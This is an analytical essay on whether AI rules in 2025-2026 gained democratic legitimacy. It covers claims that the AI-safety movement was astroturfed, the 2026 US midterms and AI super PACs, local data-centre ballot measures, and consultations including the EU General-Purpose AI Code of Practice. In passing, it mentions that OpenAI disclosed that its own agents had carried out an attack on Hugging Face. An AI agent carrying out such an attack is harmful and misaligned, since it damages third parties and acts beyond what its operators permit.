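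The signatories have no public mandate and don't claim one. Their request for tools leaves the decision about using them to governments, so it is closer to advice than to an attempt to rule. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI researcher who signed, said that democratic processes should decide the pace of AI and that this was impossible unless companies gave the public more information. OpenAI could have provided some of that information without waiting for the government.

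### Was the movement manufactured?

Opponents say the movement only looks like a spontaneous response to danger. In November 2025, David Sacks blamed distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires (Roytburg, 2025). Political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump have also used the word "doomers", and have accused the AI safety community of promoting rules that favour Anthropic (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By September, the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism itself. Critics quoted by Forlini (2026) called this a distraction from growing public concern.

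In October 2026 The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, published the most detailed version of the charge. It alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to use the Hugging Face attack, the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown.

Many of the connections it lists are real. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave the letter organisational support. Encode, which co-sponsored California's frontier AI bills, has received money from the Future of Life Institute and from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn finances. Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face attack with METR, has received money from both too. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, shared Coxon's announcement within 15 minutes. *The Wall Street Journal* published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before the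 announcement, so he had plainly prepared his publicity beforehand.

Other claims in the Stanford Review are also inaccurate. It says the letter called on the government to slow AI down, but the letter asks only for the tools to do so. The mistake is easy to make, and *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, a sympathetic essay by Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026), makes it too, saying the employees wanted Washington to back "an international slowdown". The Review also says the signatories came from every American frontier laboratory, but thezvi noted that xAI was missing. It describes Tallinn as the leader of the Future of Life Institute, but he is one of several co-founders, and its best-known leader is the physicist Max Tegmark. It counts a former employer of one Guidelight founder as an effective altruist group, but that employer is an institute best known for promoting faster technological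 progress.

The timing also counts against the theory. On 4 June, almost seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic publicly called for a coordinated way to pause AI. OpenAI itself revealed that its agents had carried out the attack, so advocates didn't invent the incident, though they certainly used it.

Effective campaigns coordinate. Rosa Parks was an experienced activist when she refused to give up her seat on a bus in Montgomery, Alabama, in 1955, though she is often remembered as a tired seamstress who acted on impulse. She had attended a workshop on desegregation that summer, and local organisers had been looking for a case around which to build a boycott. Their preparation doesn't show that segregation was tolerable. Funding doesn't show that a belief is false either, since donors usually look for people who already agree with them. The same standard should apply to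 those who campaign against regulation with money from technology investors.

A manufactured movement, or "astroturf", misrepresents who supports it or how much, as when a company pays people to pose as worried residents. The Stanford Review offers no evidence of this, and polls by organisations with no stake in the campaign find that the public is worried. The Review ends by questioning the effective altruists' "ultimate motives" without suggesting what they might be, and acknowledges that the recommendations could reduce existential risk.

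Goertzel (2026) makes a better point in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, an earlier and more careful version of the charge. He accepts that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt" but says that Coxon belonged to the network of people worried about AI before he joined OpenAI or Anthropic. If so, his resignation is weaker evidence than it first appeared. Had he joined as a sceptic, it would suggest that something inside the companies had changed his mind, but he may have learned little there that he didn't already believe.

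The same is true of organisations. A senator who hears from Encode, Redwood and the Future of Life Institute may think he has heard three independent opinions, although the institute helps to fund the other two groups.

### How legislators read a protest

Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave tested how politicians respond to protest in *Demonstrating Power* (2017). They showed Belgian national and regional politicians television news items about a demonstration, varying how many people took part, whether they agreed with one another, how committed they seemed and how respectably they behaved. Politicians who saw a larger or more united protest gave the issue more importance, moved closer to the protesters' position and were more willing to act. Size and unity had the strongest effects, and the results didn't depend on the politicians' prior views. The study measured what politicians said they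 would do, which may overstate what they would actually have done.

If American and British politicians react similarly, a march of 300 won't impress many of them. Organisers also have a reason to hide disagreement. Marchers calling to "Freeze AI" look united on television even if they would end the freeze on different terms, and a legislator who assumed they agreed would misread what they wanted.

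Politicians may also consider how much protesters give up to take part. In *The Advantage of Disadvantage* (2022), the political scientist LaGina Gause found that members of Congress were more likely to support protesters from groups with few resources. She explains that such people give up more to protest, so doing it is a clearer sign of how much they care. On that reasoning, nurses who lose a day's pay to protest should have more effect than the same number of AI researchers who protest on a day off.

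Messages from constituents can also change how legislators vote. In an experiment in New Hampshire, Daniel Bergan (2009) had advocacy groups' supporters email randomly chosen state legislators about a workplace smoking ban. Those legislators were considerably more likely to vote for the ban, although the sample was small. So if the researcher in the imagined case started a letter-writing campaign, it could change the senator's vote even if he learned nothing from it about what most of his constituents wanted.

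In the autumn of 2026, Congress seemed to respond more to the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation than to any march. According to The Stanford Review, 27 members of Congress shared Coxon's announcement. Soares told a reporter that a meeting he had arranged with one representative soon drew about six, who asked how much time was left and what they should do. In a joint statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state frontier AI laws urged the companies to work together to pace development.

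These politicians had been elected, so their support gave the campaign an authority that a petition couldn't. But sharing a post or issuing a statement has no legal force. To pass a law, they would need the votes of colleagues who had never asked to meet Soares, and many of those colleagues would want to know whether voters cared enough to reward them for supporting it.

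## Did the 2026 US midterm elections give a mandate on AI?

American voters elected a new House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate on 3 November 2026. Democrats took both chambers from the Republicans. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) put the result at 259 seats to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They wrote that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy".

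Some Democrats spoke similarly. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called the results the "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". Senator Ed Markey promised technology executives so many subpoenas that they would need to plant new forests for the paper. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) reported in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that some members saw their success as a mandate to act against large technology companies, although neither Casar nor Markey used the word "mandate" in the quoted remarks.

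An electoral mandate is the strongest claim to public authority that anyone has made for American AI policy. Unlike a march or a poll, an election lets nearly every adult citizen vote, gives all votes equal weight within a district, and produces winners who can make law.

### What a vote for a candidate shows

Robert Dahl argued in *Myth of the Presidential Mandate* (1990) that winning an election gives a president the legal powers of the office but does not show that most voters prefer the president's policies and want him to carry them out. A ballot records which candidate a voter chose but not why, and before modern opinion surveys there was no reliable way to find out. Ronald Reagan's allies claimed a mandate in 1980, when he won just under 51 per cent of the vote. In an exit poll that year, far more of his voters said they chose him because it was time for a change than because he was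 a real conservative.

Dahl's argument applies even more strongly to Congress, because a party wins a majority there through hundreds of separate races, and candidates may disagree with their party's leaders.

A party can even win while most voters reject every one of its policies. Suppose that Blue and Red disagree about three issues, and that everyone votes for the party they agree with on at least two:

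| Share of voters | Prefer on AI | Prefer on taxes | Prefer on immigration | Vote for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Blue | Blue | Red | Blue |
| 20% | Blue | Red | Blue | Blue |
| 20% | Red | Blue | Blue | Blue |
| 40% | Red | Red | Red | Red |

A party can win an election by 60 per cent to 40 even if 60 per cent of voters prefer its opponent's policy on AI, and likewise on taxes and immigration. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox. It probably didn't happen with AI in 2026, since polls showed large majorities for safety rules, but because it can happen, the size of a party's victory can't establish a mandate on any particular issue.

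An election can give a mandate on AI only if the parties offered different AI policies, voters knew the difference, and enough of them based their votes on it.

### What were the parties offering?

Voters had a fairly clear choice about data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. President Trump strongly supported building them. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken a hard line against data centres. In Ohio's Senate race, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers".

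The choice was less clear in Texas. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that Governor Greg Abbott, who had wanted the state to be the "epicenter of AI development", announced a halt to new data centre permits before the election. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, replied that the halt was in name only.

On frontier AI, the parties were harder to tell apart. Trump opposed most regulation, but not everyone in his party did. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a joint draft bill that the Republican representative Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released in June 2026. It would require large developers to publish safety plans and pay independent auditors to check their compliance every six months. In return, states would face a three-year ban on regulating how companies build AI.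 The draft used the same casualty and damage thresholds as California's SB 53 to define a catastrophe.

Democrats also disagreed with one another. According to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*, Representative Yassamin Ansari wanted the new Congress to begin with a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, while Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed favoured an agency with powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration. The party's Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, promised through a spokeswoman to address serious risks while keeping America "at the forefront of innovation". Franzen (2026) was right to conclude, in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, that there was "no single Democratic AI mandate". Someone who voted Democratic because of AI could have wanted any of these policies.

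Some of the boldest statements also came too late to inform anyone's vote. Ansari posted her agenda the day after the election. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia spoke of technology executives who build bunkers while warning of human extinction.

A few winners have a better claim to a mandate on AI than their party does. Manny Rutinel of Colorado made his work on state AI laws central to his campaign for the House, so voters in his district had a good chance of knowing about it. But Colorado's 2024 AI law mainly concerned discrimination by automated systems, and he won only one of 435 districts. Scott Wiener, who introduced California's two frontier AI bills, also won a House seat.

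### "Crucial", "major" and 1 per cent

Most claims of a mandate rely on an NBC News exit poll. Two thirds of the voters polled said that AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reported that 56 per cent also called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Twenty-three per cent answered "crucial" and 33 per cent "major". Among Democrats, 65 per cent gave one of these two answers, compared with 39 per cent of Republicans.

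These are large numbers for an issue that pollsters hardly asked about a few years earlier. But the question combined AI and data centres, so voters worried about their electricity bills would have given the same answer as voters worried about human extinction. Voters could also call as many issues "major" as they liked. In an exit poll by CBS News (2026), roughly nine in ten called government corruption a major factor in their vote, and about as many said the same of the cost of living.

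As in earlier opinion polls, AI ranks much lower when voters weigh it against other issues. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote". Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that the same respondents named AI companies and data centres among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on. As a Republican pollster, Buchanan may prefer to believe that AI didn't cost his party seats, but CBS News also found that voters most often chose the economy as their most important issue, followed by the state of democracy.

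The NBC and Cygnal results are compatible, because a voter can truthfully call AI a major factor and still vote as she would have if nobody had mentioned it. The issue was decisive only for voters who would otherwise have chosen differently or stayed at home, and neither poll measured how many there were.

Many voters seem to have been thinking mainly about the president. In its account of how Democrats won, CBS News called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump" and found majorities against his tariffs and his military action against Iran. In the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 voters, about 4 in 10 said they had voted to express opposition to Trump, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Just over half of voters told CBS they had an unfavourable view of the Democratic Party. As in 1980, much of the winning vote was against the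 people in charge.

The best evidence that AI moved votes is an August survey of 1,000 adults, which the researchers who ran it describe in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Among people who opposed data centres in their communities, 48 per cent planned to vote for a Democrat for the House and 25 per cent for a Republican. Opponents were still more likely to favour Democrats after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographic differences. This suggests that the issue helped Democrats, but a single survey can't show which opinion came first. Some people may have turned against data centres because Trump kept praising them. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but predominantly voted Republican anyway.

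Even if AI changed the result of a race, it may not have given the winner a mandate. Brown beat Husted in Ohio by 50 per cent to 45.1, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). If 2.5 per cent of voters had switched from Husted to Brown because of data centres, Brown would have narrowly lost without those switches. Data centres would then have decided the election, although 19 in every 20 of Brown's supporters would have voted for him regardless.

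In *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Gardner (2026) discusses three things separately: AI's role in the campaign, its role in voters' decisions and the election's effect on policy debates. People who claim a mandate tend to conflate them. AI was prominent in the campaign and in what politicians said afterwards, but there is much less evidence that it determined how people voted.

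### Why win rates say little about voters

Two networks of super PACs spent heavily on the elections. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns as long as it doesn't coordinate with the candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. Public First, whose donors include Anthropic's chief executive, wants stricter rules. According to NDTV Profit, their results were:

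| | Spending | Candidates backed | Won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | over $63 million | 17 | 10 | 59% |
| Leading the Future | at least $54 million | 48 | 41 | 85% |

Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided at the time. Both networks claimed success. Public First's co-founder, Brad Carson, called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, although the industry's network had the higher win rate.

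But a group can get a high win rate by supporting people who were going to win anyway. Suppose it backs 40 candidates in safe seats who each have a 95 per cent chance of winning, and eight in close races who each have a 50 per cent chance. It should expect 38 winners from the first group and four from the second, or 42 out of 48, even if its money doesn't change any votes. Leading the Future's 41 wins are close to that number, and many of its candidates did stand in safe seats. Donors have a reason to spend this way, because a legislator who didn't need their help may still take their calls.

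Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated shortly before the election that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Most of it had gone to primaries, in which each party's supporters choose its candidate. A candidate who wins a primary in a safe district will almost always win in November, so that victory is little evidence of voters' views on AI.

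The candidates didn't always agree with their backers either. Leading the Future spent heavily on Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who called for "federal guardrails" on AI. It also spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then backed state AI rules that its funders opposed. A super PAC's advertisements needn't mention its cause, which makes it still harder to infer voters' views on that cause from the results. In 2024, most advertisements from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency group that served as a model for these networks, didn't mention cryptocurrency.

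The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for a Manhattan House seat. The candidates included Alex Bores, one of the two legislators who introduced New York's RAISE Act. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that the AI network Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, while another, Public First, spent about $15 million for him. His side's network therefore spent nearly twice as much, although Miller and colleagues describe him as "buried by Big Tech's coffers".

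Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. His defeat therefore doesn't show that Democrats in Manhattan rejected AI regulation, and a victory wouldn't have shown that they favored it, since Lasher didn't oppose it. The defeat also doesn't show that the money made no difference, because Bores might have lost by more without Public First, or won if neither network had taken part.

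The primary had a clearer effect on donors. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give Leading the Future another $25 million after employees objected. Super PACs linked to the network did spend heavily on one race in the autumn, using $4.8 million to support the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Carson took this as proof that supporting data centres can't help a candidate. Her support for data centres may have hurt her, but it was such a bad year for Republicans that they also lost a Senate race in Kansas, where no Democrat had won one since 1932. Her defeat alone can't show how much data centres mattered.

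### What 40 towns decided

Some people voted directly on AI infrastructure. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 local measures on data centres in ten states (other trackers counted up to 45). Voters favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of the 41. The exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected a requirement to hold public hearings before approving large industrial projects.

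Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77 per cent of the combined vote on the measures went against data centre development, and that citizens rather than officials had started more than half of the measures. It also cites an estimate by the campaign group Data Center Resistance that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. If that is roughly right, the measures did not succeed because their supporters spent more. But the article overstates the measures' scope when it says that all the successful ones banned data centres or halted every planned one. Several applied only to data centres above a certain size, often 25 megawatts of electricity demand, or lasted only 180 days.

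Upper Sandusky, Ohio, voted on one of these limits. A company had proposed a $900 million data centre there, and residents filled public meetings until it withdrew its zoning request. Lawyers at Conserve Ohio then drafted an amendment to the city's charter to ban data centres above 25 megawatts. According to an organiser quoted in Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*, officials first told the campaigners that 155 signatures would be enough, then that they needed 212. The campaigners were 20 short with hours to go, but finished with 229. More than 76 per cent of voters approved the amendment.

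The lawyers were in much the same position as the researcher in the imagined case. Nobody had elected them, and most residents probably couldn't have explained why the limit should be 25 megawatts instead of 30. But the residents could read the amendment, hear the arguments against it and vote it down. By approving it, they gave that particular limit an authority that no electorate has given the computing threshold in a frontier AI bill.

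This authority doesn't extend far beyond the town. Many of the places that voted did so because residents already cared enough to collect signatures, so they weren't a random sample of the country. And a vote against a data centre needn't express an opinion about the models that run inside it. When respondents to the August survey explained in their own words why they opposed data centres, the environment came up in 28 per cent of responses, quality of life in 15 per cent and utility costs in 10 per cent, while 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. A resident who voted for the 25-megawatt limit might be happy for OpenAI to train its next model in Nevada without a safety test.

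None of these measures covered whether developers should have to test models before release, what the penalties should be, or whether anyone should build superintelligence. States that allow citizens' initiatives could put such questions to a vote, but voters would have to accept or reject a long technical text as a whole. The polls on SB 1047 showed how much their answer could depend on who described the measure.

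### A majority without a mandate

Politicians may act on a mandate even if voters never gave one. In *Mandate Politics* (2006), Lawrence Grossback, David Peterson and James Stimson studied the American elections of 1964, 1980 and 1994, which politicians and the press widely interpreted as messages from voters. Members of Congress moved away from their usual voting patterns and towards the supposed message, then drifted back, mostly within a year. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects something similar now. In a story that NDTV Profit carried, he said that members would fear being at odds with voters on AI more than they feared the industry's money.

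There were some signs of this by early December 2026. More than two dozen House members from both parties had joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and investigate serious AI incidents. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, hoped the parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. But he said bipartisan conversations were already under way, so the election may not be the cause.

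In November, Democrats argued about who should be in charge of AI policy in Congress. Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee on AI because people thought Congress hadn't "done anything". Some incoming House committee leaders lobbied against a similar panel in their chamber to protect their own committees' powers. On 1 December, Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer, who hadn't said whether he wanted a joint committee, as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported one.

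Meanwhile, Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill she had written with Obernolte, and might proceed without him. Lau and colleagues report that her new version would override only state laws weaker than its own rules and require audits when companies use AI to help build new models. The election made this possible by giving her party the House. She doesn't need a mandate to propose the bill, but she can't tell critics of the audit rules that voters have already decided the question.

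McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go further and ban the development of superintelligent AI, and that he thinks Trump might be persuadable on safety because "he changes his mind every day". Democrats may need to persuade him. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will have to find at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoes a bill, overriding him takes two thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives when everyone votes. Democrats are 11 short in the Senate and about 31 short in the House.

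## Do public consultations make AI rules legitimate?

A government can find out what people think of an AI rule without waiting for an election, by publishing a draft and asking for comments. One clear advantage of these public consultations over polls and elections is that respondents are usually reacting to an actual text. Governments also often cite consultations afterwards as evidence that the public had its say.

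### From the call for comments to the final rule

In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out the standard procedure for consulting the public on proposed rules. An agency publishes a proposed rule in an official journal, and anyone may send comments, usually for a month or two. Staff sort the comments, and the agency decides what to change and publishes the final rule with an explanation. The agency doesn't have to follow the majority of comments, but courts can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a significant objection.

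That duty covers binding rules. Most consultations on AI have concerned strategies, reports and voluntary codes, where officials face much less legal pressure to answer anyone. Outsiders can judge such a consultation by asking:

- Who took part?
- Who set the questions?
- Did the comments change anything?
- Did officials give reasons for rejecting the comments they rejected?

A large number of comments doesn't prove that many people took part. When the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments in 2017 on repealing its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from favouring some websites over others, it received about 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign for repeal that produced about 8.5 million of them, and one college student who supported the rules had submitted more than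 7.7 million.

### Nine hundred comments from three countries

Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, examined how the governments of the United States, Colombia and Australia had consulted people about AI. They chose these countries partly because all three had published the comments they received. For each consultation, they listed the respondents and grouped them by how they described themselves. They also looked at the background material the government supplied, how it publicised the consultation and what it did with the comments.

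Aaronson and Moreno then placed each country on a scale from the International Association for Public Participation. The scale starts with informing people, then moves to consulting them, involving them, collaborating with them and finally letting them decide. They added two steps after consulting, one for governments that acknowledged the comments and one for those that responded to them.

| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
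|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Open-weight models | National AI roadmap | Safe and responsible AI |
| Comment period | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 1 June to 4 August 2023 |
| Responses | 326 | 73 | 510 |
| Largest group | Individuals (74%) | Academics (58%) | Individuals (36% of the 447 published) |
| Government's next document | Report, July 2024 | Final roadmap, 12 February 2024 | Interim response, January 2024 |

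Aaronson and Moreno describe turnout as below 1 per cent in each country, but it was far lower than that suggests. There was roughly one response for every 52,000 Australians, one for every 700,000 Colombians and one for every million Americans. Only three of Colombia's 73 responses came from civil society organisations. Individuals sent most of the American comments, but Aaronson and Moreno think the respondents were mainly insiders with a stake in the debate over open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Their view is hard to check because a third of those individuals were anonymous.

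Australia made the most effort to consult the public. Besides taking written comments, it held 12 meetings with 549 attendances, although the government didn't publish who came. The consultation overlapped with an official report on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully claimed money back from people on welfare. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the scandal made Australians more willing to comment.

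The officials' questions were often hard for ordinary people to answer. The American agency asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. Colombia's ministry released its draft two days before the consultation opened but didn't attach it to the call for comments, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find.

Colombia published its final roadmap six days after comments closed. Staff could easily have read the 73 forms in that time, so the speed doesn't prove that they ignored them. The ministry said that comments had improved the text, but the structure and content stayed the same. The document didn't mark what had changed, so respondents had no way of finding out whether their comments had made any difference.

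The head of the American agency said it had "listened to concerns" but did not say what they were. Its report advised against restricting open-weight models for now. That would have pleased the many anonymous commenters who wanted open systems, but officials might have reached the same conclusion without any comments.

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was responsive, because none really changed its policies. This is harsh on Australia, whose interim response matched public concerns with planned measures and took up suggestions from the software company Salesforce, an insurance association and an anonymous individual. Australia also set up a temporary advisory group after people had asked for specialised oversight. However, the group consisted of experts and operated only until September 2024.

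Three cases can't show how AI consultations usually go. If anything, these governments were more open than some, since they let outsiders read the comments. Many people expect little from consultations. Aaronson and Moreno cite a finding that, on average across the countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, 32 per cent of people think a government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a consultation.

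### Two national plans

In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to write an AI Action Plan to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI. The White House then asked the public what the plan should contain. People could suggest ways to reach that goal, but the president had already chosen it. His choice was legitimate because he had campaigned on a similar policy and won, and the consultation added nothing to that legitimacy.

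The White House received more than 10,000 comments, about 30 times as many as the consultation on open-weight models received. They came from AI companies, universities, trade associations, think tanks and many individuals, including artists and writers who objected to companies training AI on their work without permission. OpenAI asked the federal government to override state AI laws, let companies train on copyrighted material, help with infrastructure and promote American AI abroad. Anthropic asked the government to test models for national security risks and tighten export controls on chips.

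The plan appeared that July and proposed more than 90 actions, including faster permits for data centres and a programme to export American AI. Agencies were to consider a state's AI rules when awarding funds, a milder measure than the override OpenAI wanted. The plan also included security testing, stronger enforcement of export controls and research into how AI models work, all of which AI safety groups had supported. It didn't mention copyright, but at the launch Trump said AI companies couldn't be expected to pay for every article their models learned from.

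The plan included requests from both companies and safety researchers, but not from the artists. The comments may not have persuaded anyone, since the administration already wanted data centres and exports. The administration also gave no reason in the plan for leaving out the artists' main complaint. That week, more than 90 organisations endorsed a rival "People's AI Action Plan" and accused the White House of letting industry lobbyists write the rules.

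Canada's government held a 30-day "national sprint" on its AI strategy in October 2025. It published an online questionnaire and appointed a task force of more than two dozen people to consult their own networks. Over 11,300 people responded, or about one in every 3,700 Canadians, a far higher rate than in any of the countries in *Lost in Translation*.

But well over a hundred civil society groups and individuals rejected the process in an open letter. They complained that a month was too short, that industry had too much weight on the task force and that the questions favoured economic growth over the harms of AI. Some of them then organised their own consultation, the People's Consultation on AI, in early 2026. The government had done well only on turnout, and these critics objected to who had set the questions.

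In February 2026 the government published a summary of the responses, prepared with the help of several AI models. A summary shows what people said, but not which suggestions the government will accept. Outsiders also need access to the original responses to judge whether the summary is trustworthy. Aaronson and Moreno had left Canada out of their study because its government, citing privacy, doesn't publish the comments it receives.

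### Europe's thousand participants

The European Union took a more ambitious approach to its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It used a multistakeholder process, in which companies, civil society, academics and officials draft or negotiate rules together. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and respect copyright, and developers of the most advanced models must also reduce "systemic" risks. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), legislators added these duties late and left them rather vague, and the usual standards bodies were too slow to supply the details. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code or in some other way.

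The Commission's AI Office chose 13 independent experts to lead four working groups and write the text. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Kicks Off Development of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical risk mitigation. Like the researcher in the imagined case, Bengio was an unelected expert drafting rules about a danger he had warned of. But a public body had appointed him, his role was known, and people could read and criticise each draft.

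Nearly 1,000 participants attended the opening meeting on the EU's AI code in September 2024, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. By the end, the AI Office counted more than 1,400 stakeholders, 18 meetings and 1,600 pieces of feedback, according to a message that CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, reposted as *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The European Partnership for Democracy calculated that civil society organisations made up only 11 per cent of participants, while nearly half came from industry.

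Speed limited what consultation on the EU's AI code of practice could achieve. In the second draft, the chairs admitted that the short time since the first had limited them mostly to clarifying and adding detail. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that some people praised the process as inclusive but found it hard to follow because of its pace and technical language.

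### What the model developers could do that others couldn't

The Commission openly invited model developers to separate workshops with the chairs, saying the Code was mainly for them. This makes some sense, since developers know which tests are practical. But *Coded for Privileged Access*, based on a joint investigation of the process by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, found that other participants never received the promised minutes of these workshops.

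In the general meetings, participants had to submit questions in advance through an app and vote for the ones they liked. The AI Office normally took the top ten. Participants couldn't unmute themselves or write in a chat, though they could react with emojis. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the human rights organisation Article 19 said officials told the groups at that workshop that only minor changes were still possible.

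Industry felt outnumbered too. Google complained to the Commission that others "heavily outweighed" model developers. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobby paper filed with the German parliament, said that civil society members led the working groups. Google was right about the numbers, but model developers had their own workshops, so they didn't need to win votes on which questions to ask.

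Three consultancies helped the AI Office run the process, and all had commercial ties to large technology companies. Microsoft, for example, had named one of them, Wavestone, a partner of the year. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that the two campaign groups were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest. The consultancies mostly handled logistics, but insiders said they also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters, a job that gives someone a chance to decide which objections the drafters notice.

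### From "must" to "reasonable efforts"

The main complaints are about changes between the second draft, of December 2024, and the third, of March 2025. The second draft required developers of the most advanced models to assess risks including large-scale illegal discrimination. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, for assessment of that risk to become optional, and the third draft made it optional. The second draft also required developers to check other people's datasets for copyright problems, but the third required only "reasonable efforts" to obtain information.

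Civil society groups objected quickly. A joint letter, 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), protested that the third draft had also made measures against child sexual abuse material voluntary. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the human rights group WITNESS recalls complaining about a move away from outside evaluation as the default.

Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the companies successfully lobbied for a weaker Code. Its evidence is better than usual because it could compare the lobby papers with the drafts, and the changes match the requests. But the companies weren't the only ones who objected to the Code's demands. The legal scholar Martin Ebers argued in Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025) that even the third draft went beyond the Act, for instance by requiring outside assessments of systemic risk before release. The chairs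 may have cut some duties because a lawyer convinced them that those duties had no basis in the Act.

The final Code, published in July 2025, names four risks that the developers of the most advanced models must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. Developers must also consider threats to fundamental rights, but have more discretion over which ones count. The four mandatory risks are close to the AI safety community's own concerns. This lends some support to Deborah Raji's fear, in 2023, that attention to catastrophe would push discrimination aside, although in this case much of the pressure came from Google and Microsoft.

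### Complaints from all sides

Several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act protested against the final Code of Practice. In a letter quoted in Andrews's *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they said the Commission had allowed public transparency measures to be removed late in the process. They also said that most developers had reportedly seen the full final draft, while Parliament had not been consulted on the changes. The European Writers' Council's *Code of Practice* records a similar appeal from writers and human rights groups to restore public transparency. An industry association, by contrast, called the Code too prescriptive and said it exceeded the Act.

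Complaints from both sides don't show that the Code struck a fair balance. The industry association and the legislators both objected to what the Code required, but the legislators also objected to the developers' early access to the text, and a balanced result wouldn't have resolved that objection.

The developers' strongest advantage was that they could refuse to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, wrote that some people in the EU had come to measure the Code's success by how many large companies signed it, which let companies demand changes in exchange for signing. In February 2025, months before the text was final, Meta announced that it wouldn't sign. Nemitz, a former Commission official, and Oueslati thought the Commission had more leverage than it was using, because it could give the Code legal force across the EU without any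 company's signature.

Ebers objected to the lack of procedural rules. A regulation sets the procedure for formal European standards, but the Act contains few rules on how to write a code. He also overstated his case by claiming that the drafting had no input from Parliament and no oversight from member states. According to the Commission's timeline, Parliament invited the chairs to a meeting in December 2024, and national representatives received regular briefings, although these did not give them a vote.

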